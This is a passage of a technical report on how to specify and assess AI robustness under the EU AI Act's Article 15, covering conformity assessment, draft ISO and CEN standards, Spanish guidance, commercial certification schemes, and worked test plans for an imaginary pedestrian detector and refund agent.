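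Neither of this report's two imaginary systems would have to meet Article 15 directly. One handles a shop's refunds, a use that Annex III does not list. The other detects pedestrians for a car, and vehicle law is in Section B of Annex I, which lists product laws. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by those laws, and the Act's requirements take effect for them only as far as the EU writes them into the sector's own rules. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into Section B and instructed the Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law, with those requirements to apply by 2 August 2028.

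Two further changes in the amendment affect Article 15. If a system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets certain conditions in it, authorities will treat the system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The system must still meet the rule on errors and faults. The Commission must also specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, and may then limit duties such as those in Article 15 for products those laws cover.

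### Who carries out the assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) distinguishes an internal procedure, set out in Annex VI, from a third-party procedure, set out in Annex VII. Under Article 43, most uses listed in Annex III follow the internal procedure, in which the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore decide for itself whether its robustness tests are adequate, and no outsider has to see the results before the product goes on sale.

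The main exception in Annex III is biometrics, meaning remote identification of people, some systems that sort people into categories, and emotion recognition. Providers of these systems may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards (European standards written to support a particular law) or common specifications, which the Commission can issue as a substitute. The German engineering association VDE explains that where neither is available, the third-party procedure is compulsory. Without standards, a provider of face recognition therefore has to use an outside assessor, while a provider of hiring software still assesses itself, with no official standard to follow.

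The outside assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. Under the procedure reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VII*, the notified body mainly examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the particular AI system. It may demand more evidence or tests. If the provider's own tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself. It then either issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which states any conditions for its validity, or refuses and gives detailed reasons.

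Annex VII does not define "adequate tests", so one notified body might test a face recognition system in poor light, on older cameras and against people in disguise, while another tests it only in poor light. Both would be following the procedure and would issue certificates with the same title.

AI in products such as medical devices follows a third route. The manufacturer uses the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and that procedure also checks compliance with Article 15. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside assessor if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendment, a manufacturer with a high-risk AI system may use this option only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for such systems. Manufacturers therefore cannot use it while no standard or specification covers robustness.

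Notified bodies also need a designation for the type of AI they assess, and the amendment adds a list of codes for these types. Systems that process images and video have their own code, while agents come under a catch-all code for emerging technologies. A notified body with long experience of image classifiers might therefore not be authorised to assess an agent.

### Standards in preparation

If a provider applies a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider without one has to work out and defend its own interpretation of "appropriate". Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the Commission's request for standards on the Act in May 2023. Tamponi and colleagues report that the deadline was 30 April 2025, but that the standards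 were later expected in early 2026.

The draft standard prEN 18229-2, which covers accuracy and robustness, is meant to make Article 15 usable. In December 2025, AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, described the standard as still under development and expected it to become the basic European standard for assessing both properties. According to VDE, another draft, prEN 18285, sets out phases of assessment and the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements.

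More is public about the international series ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, the kind of mathematical proof behind "certified robustness". Sources disagree about the legal status of part 1. Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard, whereas KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, lists it as published but not harmonised. KIOS's description fits the content better, because an overview of methods contains no requirements that a provider could meet.

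Part 3 covers statistical methods, which estimate robustness from test results, and is the most relevant to a certifier. ISO (2025) circulated a full draft for comment in December of that year. It sets out a sequence of steps:

1. Before development, the organisation describes the intended domain of use and lists the changes the system must withstand, with their variability and intensity.
2. It sets a threshold for each robustness property and justifies it in writing. If it can't do so yet, it sets one during development, based on the system's baseline performance.
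3. After development, it tests each change separately where possible, compares the result with the threshold, and then tests meaningful combinations of changes.
4. If the finished network moves to different hardware or software, the organisation should check that it still meets its thresholds, because lower numerical precision can alter its outputs.

The third step would require anyone who claims to follow the standard to test combinations. The draft does not explain how to decide which combinations are meaningful.

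ISO divides robustness into two classes. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the intended use, including attacks. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, examples are a poor microphone and technical terms borrowed from English. Out-of-domain robustness concerns inputs from outside that use, such as Austrian German. Testing on Austrian speakers shows a buyer what to expect if some of them use the product, but doesn't imply that it suits them.

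The draft offers several ways to measure robustness. One compares performance under normal and changed conditions and counts the system as robust if the drop is below the threshold. Another changes individual inputs and counts how many responses violate a stated expectation, for example that swapping two neighbouring letters must not alter the output. A third estimates the probability of a failure and compares it with a maximum set beforehand. ISO also describes two methods that are more mathematical, but restricts them to comparing networks with each other.

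The choice between these measures can decide whether a system passes. Suppose an assessor shows the pedestrian detector 1,000 pictures that each contain a pedestrian, first in clear weather and then with fog. The detector finds 980 of the pedestrians in clear weather. In fog it misses 40 of those but finds ten that it had missed before, for a total of 950. Performance has dropped by three percentage points, but the output has changed on 50 pictures, or 5%. If the threshold is 4% and the stated expectation is that fog must not change the output, the detector passes on the first measure and fails on the second.

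The draft sets no thresholds. Organisations must choose them in advance, based on the task, the context and good practice. One provider could justify allowing performance to drop by five points and its competitor by two, and both could claim to follow the standard. An assessor who measures only the drop needs a separate minimum for performance under the changed conditions, so that a system that was poor to begin with cannot pass.

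The draft provides little help with testing agents. It covers neural networks, which include language models but not the other parts of an agent, such as a payment tool that times out. Almost all of ISO's examples are changes to the input, such as noise, accents and typing errors. The most relevant property in the draft is reachability, which is whether a system that acts over several steps can end up in a given set of states. For the refund agent, one such state is "customer paid twice". But ISO advises using statistical methods to test reachability only when the range of possible outputs is small enough, and an agent that writes free text and chooses its own actions has a very large range.

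### General or specific standards

Both prEN 18229-2 and the ISO/IEC series are general, or "horizontal", standards, which apply across many uses and sectors. Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards alone are not enough for robustness, because which changes matter depends on the use case, the data and the type of model. A system that reads CT scans, for instance, may need to cope with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses, which are irrelevant to hiring software. A standard written for both has to stay abstract, so each provider fills in the details, and a provider under commercial pressure may choose tests that its system is likely to pass. Tamponi and colleagues also point out that the Commission formally requested concrete, verifiable specifications, and at least a range of technical options with guidance on when to use each.

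They propose several layers instead. General standards would define principles and terms. Standards for each domain would list the changes a system is likely to encounter there, their causes and possible countermeasures. A public repository would hold recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, and providers could propose additions as methods improve.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre, whose position Tamponi and colleagues also report, argues for general standards. It wants a small number of requirements for all sectors, with special provisions only where strictly necessary, and expects the general ones to be clear and prescriptive enough to apply to a specific product. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one text can be both general and prescriptive, but concede that general standards are more efficient to write and maintain. General standards also cover products that no committee foresaw,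 and products such as a shop's refund agent, for which a dedicated standard would probably take a long time to appear.

The delays also support the general approach. The standards bodies have already missed their deadline for general texts, and writing a separate list of changes for every domain would take even longer. The proposed repository would be quicker to update, but its contents would be informative only, so a provider that followed them would gain no presumption of conformity. The providers who contribute methods would also benefit from lenient ones.

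ISO's draft of part 3, which was only planned when Tamponi and colleagues wrote, suggests how to divide the work. All products can go through the same steps in the same order: list the changes, set thresholds before testing, then test the changes separately and in combination. The list and the thresholds have to depend on the product. For car cameras, a specialist committee could at least agree on the visibility at which to test detectors in fog, so that two certificates would refer to the same conditions. The criticism holds here, because the draft leaves every such choice to the organisation that runs the assessment.

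### Official advice from Spain

While there are no standards, national authorities can publish advice. AESIA developed its robustness guide with participants in a Spanish regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies try out the Act's requirements. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA plans to update it to reflect the new standards and the postponement.

AESIA describes robustness through five properties. Reliability is consistency between earlier and later values. Stability and sensitivity both concern how much the output may change when the input changes; stability suits tasks such as classification, while sensitivity suits numerical outputs, such as the dose from an insulin pump. Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output, and therefore whether the system reaches correct outputs for the right reasons. Reachability has the same meaning as in ISO's draft.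 These properties describe how the system responds to change, so they do not replace a list of robustness dimensions, which describes the kinds of change. For example, an assessor could get different results when measuring stability under typing errors, under a change of dialect and under attack.

The guide's worked example is a system that flags false reports of crimes. Its worst error is to label a genuine report as false, because the report may then go uninvestigated. To test whether single words can change the classification, AESIA recommends selecting equal numbers of true and false reports and generating variants of each by randomly changing 5% of the words, using a broad Spanish vocabulary.

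A small company could run this test in a day, and it addresses a risk identified beforehand. However, replacing words at random can change the meaning. If one of the ten changes turns "stole" into "bought", the complaint no longer describes a crime, and a changed label may be correct. A classifier's labels could also stay the same when random words are replaced but differ between a fluent and a halting account of the same theft. An assessor should therefore check a sample of the variants by hand and add versions in which people retell the same events in their own words.

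AESIA also warns that such a test is "local". If a classifier recognises one picture of a car after it is rotated by five degrees, that does not show that it will recognise others, so the test needs to be repeated on many different samples. AESIA also stresses the point in the Act's preamble that a system may need to stop in a controlled way when it leaves the conditions in which it works safely. An assessor would then test whether it stops when it should.

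### What commercial schemes test

Companies already sell assessments to providers who don't want to wait. The available descriptions of the two arrangements below come from the sellers or are based on their announcements, so they are evidence of what the companies offer, not of how well it works.

The British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and sells certification, announced three assessments on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes them. The first follows Annex VII for high-risk biometric systems and covers documentation, quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and data. It is a pilot because BSI has not yet been designated a notified body. Until it is, customers can use the pilot to prepare for a conformity assessment but cannot get the legal certificate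 from it.

BSI's second scheme tests finished applications built on large language models, including their instructions, data sources and safeguards, which avoids the mistake of testing the model alone. Biometric Update lists its measures as correctness, factual consistency, relevance to the context, toxicity and the quality of summaries, but not robustness. The refund agent could give correct and polite answers throughout such a test, and the customer would still not know what it does when the payment tool times out. The scheme produces an independent evaluation that identifies strengths and areas for improvement.

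The third scheme examines how a provider identifies and controls the risks of a particular product. Its criteria come from a risk management framework by NIST, the US standards agency, and from the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. Successful customers receive a certificate and a BSI mark. These certify risk management, but of the three schemes' results, they are the one a buyer could most easily mistake for proof that a product is robust. For example, a company whose agent is weak under attack could manage that risk well by documenting the weakness and limiting each refund to €20.

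The German testing company TÜV SÜD intends to use test results from QuantPi, a software firm that tests AI systems, as evidence in conformity assessments, initially for robots and other machines. QuantPi's platform needs no access to a system's internal parameters or training data. It runs a defined number of tests and reports the results with confidence limits, which mark the range where the true value probably lies. According to the two companies' joint press release, a notified body for machinery law has formally recognised QuantPi's evidence.

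Confidence limits improve on a score alone, but they describe uncertainty only under the conditions tested. If QuantPi tested a warehouse robot only in good light, a narrow interval around 99% would not show how the robot performs in the dark. The press release specifies neither robustness dimensions nor pass marks. It describes QuantPi's quality management as "aligned" with ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. This is a weaker claim than accreditation, which means an independent body has confirmed that a laboratory meets the standard.

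### Proposals in the United States

In the United States, outside assessment of AI exists largely as competing proposals. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. It argues that outside assessors are likely to have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and to bring a wider range of expertise. But it calls effective assessment an open technical problem, because evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend and there is little agreement on the main risks. A law that required an audit without naming the dimensions to test would therefore leave American assessors with the same choices that European assessors face under Article 15.

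### The instruments compared

The table compares the main European and international instruments. "Outside assessor" means that someone other than the provider must carry out or check the assessment.

| Instrument | Are dimensions named? | Are metrics fixed? | Are pass marks fixed? | Is an outside assessor required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Broadly: errors, faults, inconsistencies and attacks | No; the provider declares its own accuracy metrics | No; "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" | For some biometric systems and some products; not for most Annex III uses |
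| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Two broad classes; the organisation lists the changes | No; several measures to choose from | No; the organisation sets and justifies them before testing | No |
| AESIA's guide | Five properties of the system's response | Recommendations only | None that bind | No |
| BSI, biometric systems (pilot) | As in Article 15 | None beyond the Act's | None beyond the Act's | Yes, but BSI still lacks its designation |
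| BSI, language model applications | Robustness is not among the listed measures | The announcement lists measures of answer quality | None announced | BSI assesses; the scheme is voluntary |
| BSI, product risk management | No; it assesses how the provider manages risks | No performance metrics announced | None announced | BSI assesses; the scheme is voluntary |
| TÜV SÜD and QuantPi | None announced | Results come with confidence limits; no metrics announced | None announced | QuantPi tests; the arrangement is voluntary |

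## Choosing the dimensions and specifying the tests

Since neither the EU AI Act nor the draft standards list the changes to test, the assessor has to choose them and be able to defend the choice. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Describe the intended use.
2. List the changes the system will meet there.
3. Remove those that cannot occur, and record why.
4. Merge those that test the same thing.
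5. Fix a range of severity for each.
6. Write the test: the perturbation, the measure, the tasks and the number of runs.

The assessor should finish all six before running any test that counts. AESIA's guide contains a similar sequence for providers but lets them go back after a poor result to add metrics, redesign the experiments or correct the analysis. This is sensible for a developer still improving a product, but an assessor who did the same could keep changing the test until the system passed.

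### Describing the intended use

The description should cover the users, the typical inputs, the tools the system relies on and any attackers it may face. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* includes all of these in what it calls the operational envelope. The description should also explain what happens to the system's output, because that determines which errors matter.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) derives test limits from hazards for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for country roads that exists only in simulation. A radar tracks objects ahead, and if the car is due to hit one within four seconds, a machine-learning model checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. SMIRK's developers identified two hazards. The system could miss a pedestrian, which can be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something else, which can be fatal too, and the driver can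 do nothing about it. They therefore set a separate limit for each hazard. The model may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and its false alarm rate may be at most 0.1% per picture within 80 metres.

The same reasoning determines several details of the pedestrian detector's tests. At 50 km/h, a car travels 56 metres in four seconds. If the car needs that much warning, the test pictures must include pedestrians at that distance, because good recall at 15 metres in fog does not show that the detector can recognise people that far away. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, as SMIRK's does, the earlier claim's limit of 5% false alarms allows one every two seconds. That is tolerable only if the car waits for the radar or for several pictures to agree before it brakes.

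A car that combines pictures also needs a measure for sequences. One of SMIRK's requirements is that in 99% of five-picture sequences, the model misses a pedestrian in at most one picture. The limit for single pictures does not guarantee this. If a model misses pedestrians in 7% of pictures and the misses are independent, it will miss two or more out of five in about 4.2% of sequences. It would have to lower its miss rate to about 3.3% to meet the requirement. In practice, misses tend to cluster, because somebody half hidden by a parked van stays half hidden for several pictures. The assessor therefore has to measure the model's performance on sequences directly.

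The most important detail about the refund agent is that it makes payments without staff approval, so a wrong decision costs money at once. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue that an agent which fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. AESIA would also include reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a customer who asks for a refund on a friend's order.

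### Listing the changes

People who list changes from memory tend to include the weather but overlook parts of the car itself, such as the windscreen. To address this, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) sorts problems with car cameras by origin: manufacturing, ageing, use, the environment, and interaction with the rest of the car. It starts from an earlier list of 30 factors and arrives at a table of 22, including loose mountings, scratched lenses, unstable power and distortion by a curved windscreen.

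The table is a good start, but it covers the camera rather than the scene, so it omits fog and unfamiliar clothing. Shahbeigi and colleagues also left out faults that only slow the camera down or lose pictures, because these do not alter the pictures that reach the model. These faults matter here because the detector's certificate also covers the camera, and the car cannot react to a pedestrian in a lost picture. Their position paper illustrates the method with assumed expert opinions, so an assessor would still need to consult camera engineers.

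*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists failure modes for agents, with their causes and warning signs. Causes that could affect the refund agent include new groups of users, timeouts, changed interfaces and excessive permissions. For written input, Tamponi and colleagues distinguish changes to characters, words and sentences. The 12 families in *AgentPerturb* cover flawed information. The shop will find further entries in its own records, such as complaints and suppliers' notices of software updates.

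An assessor can't prove that a list is complete, but can estimate how much is missing. SMIRK's reviewers inspected the requirements individually before comparing their findings, and the team used the overlap to estimate how much work remained. The same technique, known as capture-recapture, works for a list of changes. If one engineer lists 20 changes and another lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Together they have named 23, so about two are missing. The estimate will be too low if both engineers overlook the same obscure changes, which is likely if they have the same training, so it helps to ask people from different departments.

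### Removing and merging changes

A change can come off the list if it cannot occur in the operating domain or cannot affect the system. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of deliberate attacks, which are crucial for self-driving cars but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist's forecasts. The recorded reason for removing a change should be a fact about the system or its surroundings. SMIRK's developers gave security a low priority because the safety process they followed does not cover it. This is acceptable for a simulation, but it would be inadequate for a real car, because the choice of process does not make attacks less likely.

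Conditions excluded from the operating domain can still occur. The refund agent's domain is requests in English, but a customer might write in German. In a test of that case, the correct outcome is for the agent to hand the request to staff. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also counts it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and asks for human review. SMIRK has a filter that rejects input unlike its training data, to prevent braking for the wrong objects. An assessor would need to test that such a filter rejects those objects and that it accepts pedestrians, because it might reject one in an unusual costume.

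Two changes can be merged if they have the same effect on the system and require the same response. Shahbeigi and colleagues list knocks, loosened mountings and misplaced cameras separately, but note that the first two tend to occur together with misplacement. All three displace the model's view, so one test of the camera's angle can cover them. By contrast, a payment tool that refuses a connection may look the same to the agent as one that pays but never confirms the payment. These failures need separate tests because the agent should retry after the first, but retrying after the second would pay the customer twice.

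Correlated failures are not enough reason to merge two dimensions, because failures on different dimensions often overlap only partly. An assessor who is unsure can run a pilot with the same tasks under both changes. Dropping one dimension is reasonable only if nearly the same tasks fail under both, and the assessor should then keep the harsher test.

The record of these decisions might include the following entries:

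| System | Proposed change | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Darkness at night | Remove, but test tunnels | The domain is daytime driving, which includes tunnels |
| Detector | Upside-down pictures | Remove | The camera's bracket fits only one way round |
| Detector | Knocks, loose mounting, misplacement | Merge into "tilted camera" | All three displace the view |
| Agent | Requests in German | Keep, with handover as the correct outcome | Customers can type in any language |
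| Agent | Errors in speech recognition | Remove | Customers can only type |
| Agent | Later edits to the shop's refund policy | Remove | The policy text is part of the certified version, so an edit requires new tests |
| Agent | Refused connection; lost payment confirmation | Keep separate | A second attempt is safe only after a refused connection |

Even a short list of factors produces many combinations. Shahbeigi and colleagues give each factor two or three states and count 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 feasible combinations in their five groups. That makes 252 situations if an assessor examines each group separately, but about 80 million if any situation in one group can coincide with any in the others. They leave the choice of which to test first to future work, so their grid is more useful as a checklist than as a test plan.

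### Setting the range of severity

The definition of severity should not depend on how well the system performs. Shahbeigi and colleagues give the example of a scratched lens, where severity is "normal" if the scratch is visually insignificant, "low" if the AI can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection. The system would then pass any low-severity test by definition. The share of the lens covered by scratches is a better scale because an engineer can measure it without running the model.

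The assessor can take the limits of the range from weather records, maintenance reports or logs of past faults. Testing at several levels inside the operating domain shows whether performance declines gradually. A further test just outside the domain shows how close the system is to a sudden failure, but its result does not count towards the certification decision.

Changes to an agent's data have no natural unit of measurement. Rabanser and colleagues define three levels of change. The mild level renames fields, for example from "flight_number" to "flightNumber". The medium level also changes dates, times and the structure of answers, and the severe level adds abbreviations and irrelevant material. Other testers can reproduce these levels easily, but each level adds several changes at once, so testers can't tell which change caused a drop in performance between two levels.

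The number of changes also does not measure how dangerous they are. Swapping day and month is a single change, but it can lead to a wrongful refund. If the day is above 12, the swapped date is invalid in the old format, which gives the agent a hint that the format has changed. If day and month are the same number, the swap has no effect. That leaves 132 of the 365 days in a year, or 36%, on which the agent can misread the date without any sign of an error. The mistake matters only if it moves the purchase across the shop's thirty-day limit. A test with randomly chosen orders would therefore consist mostly of tasks in which the new format could do no harm, so the assessor has to select orders for which a misread date would change the decision.

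### Measuring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues provide formulas for several of the measures an assessor needs. For outcome consistency, the tester runs each task several times and calculates its success rate p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. With five runs, the possible scores are:

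| Successful runs out of five | Success rate p | Score (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.04 |

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². If an agent runs each of four tasks five times and succeeds 5, 5, 4 and 2 times, its consistency is (1 + 1 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.60, and its average success rate is 80%.

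An agent that fails every run of every task also scores 1, so consistency means little without the success rate. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time has a true consistency of 0, but its expected score after five runs is 0.20, because on some tasks it will get the same result in four or all five runs by luck. After 20 runs, its expected score is 0.05. Assessors should therefore compare consistency scores only if they come from the same number of runs.

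An agent can reach the same outcome through different steps in different runs. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy and then pays in one run, but pays before checking the policy in another. Rabanser and colleagues have one measure for the mix of actions and another for their order. Both runs contain the same actions, so the mix scores 1. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the order scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The second measure matters more for a shop, because an agent that pays before checking the policy will eventually pay a refund it should have refused.

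### Measuring robustness as a ratio

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under a change by its accuracy without it, and cap the result at 1. They calculate this ratio separately for tool faults, environment changes (such as new data formats) and rephrased prompts. An agent that succeeds on 90% of ordinary tasks and 81% of rephrased ones has a prompt robustness of 0.9.

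The ratio separates robustness from general ability, which helps researchers but can mislead a certifier. An agent that succeeds on 40% of tasks both with and without rephrasing gets a perfect ratio of 1.0, although it fails customers far more often than the agent with 0.9. Accuracy without any change, often called clean accuracy, therefore needs its own pass mark. The robustness claims for the two running examples also set a minimum for performance under the change.

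Capping the ratio at 1 also hides cases where an agent does better on the rephrased tasks. This may be due to chance, but the new wording may also have made the tasks easier. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rephrased version mentions France and names Paris directly, which saves the agent two steps. If the ratio were uncapped, a value well above 1 would prompt the assessor to look for such errors.

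### What Rabanser and colleagues found

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, the use of files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times. GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each prompt in the style of real users, with abbreviations and typing errors. In the fault test, the software made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2. The environment test used the medium level of changes.

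Over this period, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it. Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and to changes in the environment. Results on rephrased prompts varied much more, as most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's customer service tasks leave few ways to act on a misunderstanding, whereas misreading a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search.

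Rephrasing may do little harm to the refund agent, whose work resembles τ-bench, but the study used one scaffold for each benchmark, and another might give different results. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model, which is a good reason to count wrongful refunds separately from other failures. For most models there, the agent's stated confidence was unrelated to whether it had succeeded, so the assessor has to test directly whether the agent hands cases to staff when it should.

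### When almost every system passes

A score close to 1 can mean that the system is robust or that the test is easy. The fault test of Rabanser and colleagues seems to have been fairly easy. In their published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, before the agent sees the fault. The agent therefore sees a fault in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), which gives it a 19% chance of seeing at least one in a ten-call task. Even an agent that gave up at the first fault would keep about 81% of its clean accuracy.

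Most of these faults are also easy to recognise, because the tool times out or returns an error. Incomplete, malformed and empty answers make up only a tenth of the faults, or roughly one call in 500, but they may be more dangerous because an agent can mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one. The environment test mostly replaces one common format with another, such as "14:00:00" with "2:00 PM". Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes agents face and left out database migrations and new versions of tools.

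An assessor can check whether a test is too easy by counting the tasks in which the system encountered the change. The assessor can also run a deliberately weakened system, such as the refund agent without its error-handling instructions. If that version also scores close to 1, the test does not distinguish good error handling from bad. If the test passes both checks, the assessor can raise the severity until performance drops, which shows how much margin the system has.

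*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends concentrating tests on the most informative conditions, even if they are rare in practice. The payment tool may time out only once in 1,000 payments, but the test can make it time out in every task. The result shows how well the agent handles a timeout. To predict losses, the assessor has to combine this result with the frequency of timeouts. If the agent mishandles 5% of timeouts, about one payment in 20,000 will go wrong.

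### Testing against deliberate attack

Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their study, and they describe threat models for agents as an open challenge because an attacker may work through tools, memory or a long conversation. A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can access. Without one, the scope of an attack test is undefined, so two assessors could test quite different things under the same name.

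For the refund agent, the attacker might be a customer who has an ordinary account, wants a refund they aren't owed, and knows the published refund policy but cannot enter the shop's internal systems. For the detector, the attacker might be someone who can alter objects in the street but has no access to the car. A thief with a stolen staff password belongs to a different threat model, and the assessor should record whether the assessment covers that model.

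The assessor also has to set an effort budget that specifies how many testers take part, what skills and equipment they have, how many hours they work and how many attempts they make. The share of attackers an agent withstands can't be interpreted without the number of attempts each attacker made. If each attempt to deceive the agent has an independent 10% chance of success, the agent withstands 90% of attackers who try once, 59% of those who try five times and 12% of those who try 20 times.

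A realistic budget depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Nobody would spend a month on a single €100 refund, but a method that works on hundreds of orders could be worth that effort. The testers should also adapt to the system, as a real attacker would. If they only repeat a published list of attacks, the developers may already have trained the system to resist them.

Testing a system against attacks can prove that a weakness exists, but a clean result shows only that these testers did not find one with this budget. An assessor can collect pictures of fog that represent the conditions on the road, but nobody can draw a representative sample of future attackers and their ideas. More effort makes a clean result more reassuring, though it still does not prove that the system has no weakness. A mathematical guarantee can completely rule out only the narrow class of attacks that it covers.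 Assessors should therefore report results under attack separately from results under ordinary changes, and state the threat model and the budget next to them.

### The two specifications

The specifications below combine these choices. All limits and quantities are illustrative. The numbers of tasks and runs are provisional until the assessor has calculated how much uncertainty is acceptable in the decision. Levels marked "for information" are outside the operating domain and do not count towards the decision.

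The detector normally gives the same picture the same label, so one run per picture is enough. At every level, the test measures recall on 5,000 pictures with a pedestrian and false alarms on 5,000 pictures without one.

| Dimension | Perturbation | Severity | Measure | Tasks | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Clear daylight | Recall and false alarms | 10,000 pictures | 1 |
| Fog | Real fog; haze added to the baseline pictures as a separate check | Visibility of 200, 150 and 100 m; 75 m for information | Recall and false alarms | 10,000 pictures per level | 1 |
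| Low light | Tunnels and underpasses | 1,000, 200 and 50 lux; 20 lux for information | Recall and false alarms | 10,000 pictures per level | 1 |
| Covered lens | Dirt or other material on the lens | 2%, 5% and 10% of its area; 20% for information | Recall and false alarms | 10,000 pictures per level | 1 |
| Tilted camera | Camera turned away from its correct position | 1, 2 and 4 degrees; 6 degrees for information | Recall and false alarms | 10,000 pictures per level | 1 |
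| Unfamiliar streets | Cities that are absent from the training data | Five cities, each with its own result | Recall and false alarms | 10,000 pictures per city | 1 |
| Lost pictures | Camera loses pictures at random | 1%, 2% and 4% of pictures; 8% for information | Share of five-picture sequences with more than one miss | 5,000 sequences per level | 1 |
| Fog with a covered lens | Both changes at once | 150 m and 5% of the lens | Recall and false alarms | 10,000 pictures | 1 |
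| Deliberate attack | Attacker can alter objects in the street but cannot access the car | Two specialists, 160 hours in total | Share of scenes in which no attempt causes an error | 200 scenes | Up to 5 attempts per scene |

The refund agent needs repeated runs because its behaviour varies. Most rows use the same 200 requests so that the assessor can see which ones fail under several changes. A misread date would alter the decision in 100 of those requests.

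| Dimension | Perturbation | Severity | Measure | Tasks | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and consistency | None | Ordinary requests | Success rate, outcome consistency, wrongful refunds | 200 requests | 5 |
| Rephrased requests | Same facts in different words | Light rewording; casual style in a new order; fragments with typing errors | Success rate, also as an uncapped ratio to the baseline | Same 200 | 5 versions per level, 1 run each |
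| Changed data formats | Order database returns data in a new form | Renamed fields; month before day; both | Success rate, wrongful refunds | Same 200 | 5 per level |
| Visible tool fault | A tool refuses the connection or returns an error | Once; twice in a row; throughout | Correct payment, refusal or handover | Same 200 | 5 per level |
| Incomplete answer | Order database leaves out part of the order | One field missing; half the fields missing | Correct outcome or handover, wrongful refunds | Same 200 | 5 per level |
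| Lost confirmation | Payment goes through, but the tool does not confirm it | Confirmation arrives a minute late; never arrives | Double payments | 100 requests where a refund is due | 5 per level |
| Outside the domain | Request in another language, or an order of €500 or more | €500 to €600; above €600; German; French | Share handed to staff | 100 requests per level | 5 |
| Combined changes | Month before day, with only an order number from the customer; lost confirmation, with a repeated request | Both changes in every task | Wrongful refunds, double payments | 100 requests per combination | 5 |
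| Deliberate attack | Customer with an ordinary account seeks a refund that is not due | Two experienced testers, 160 hours in total | Share of cases in which no attempt obtains a refund | 200 cases | Up to 5 attempts per case |

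## Setting pass marks and combining the results

After the tests, the assessor has a robustness profile and must turn it into a yes or no. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, defined three ways to express a classifier's overall error when it faces several kinds of attack:

- The expected error is Σ pᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is the error rate under attack i and pᵢ is how often attackers choose it.
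- The maximum error is the largest eᵢ.
- The per-attack vector keeps every eᵢ separate and compares each with its own threshold.

The same definitions work for fog or tool faults, and they lead to four decision rules. Two of the rules use expected error. The plain average weights every dimension equally, while the exposure-weighted sum weights each condition by how often it occurs in practice. The worst-dimension rule uses the maximum error. The all-must-pass rule uses the vector and sets a separate pass mark for each dimension.

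### One profile under four rules

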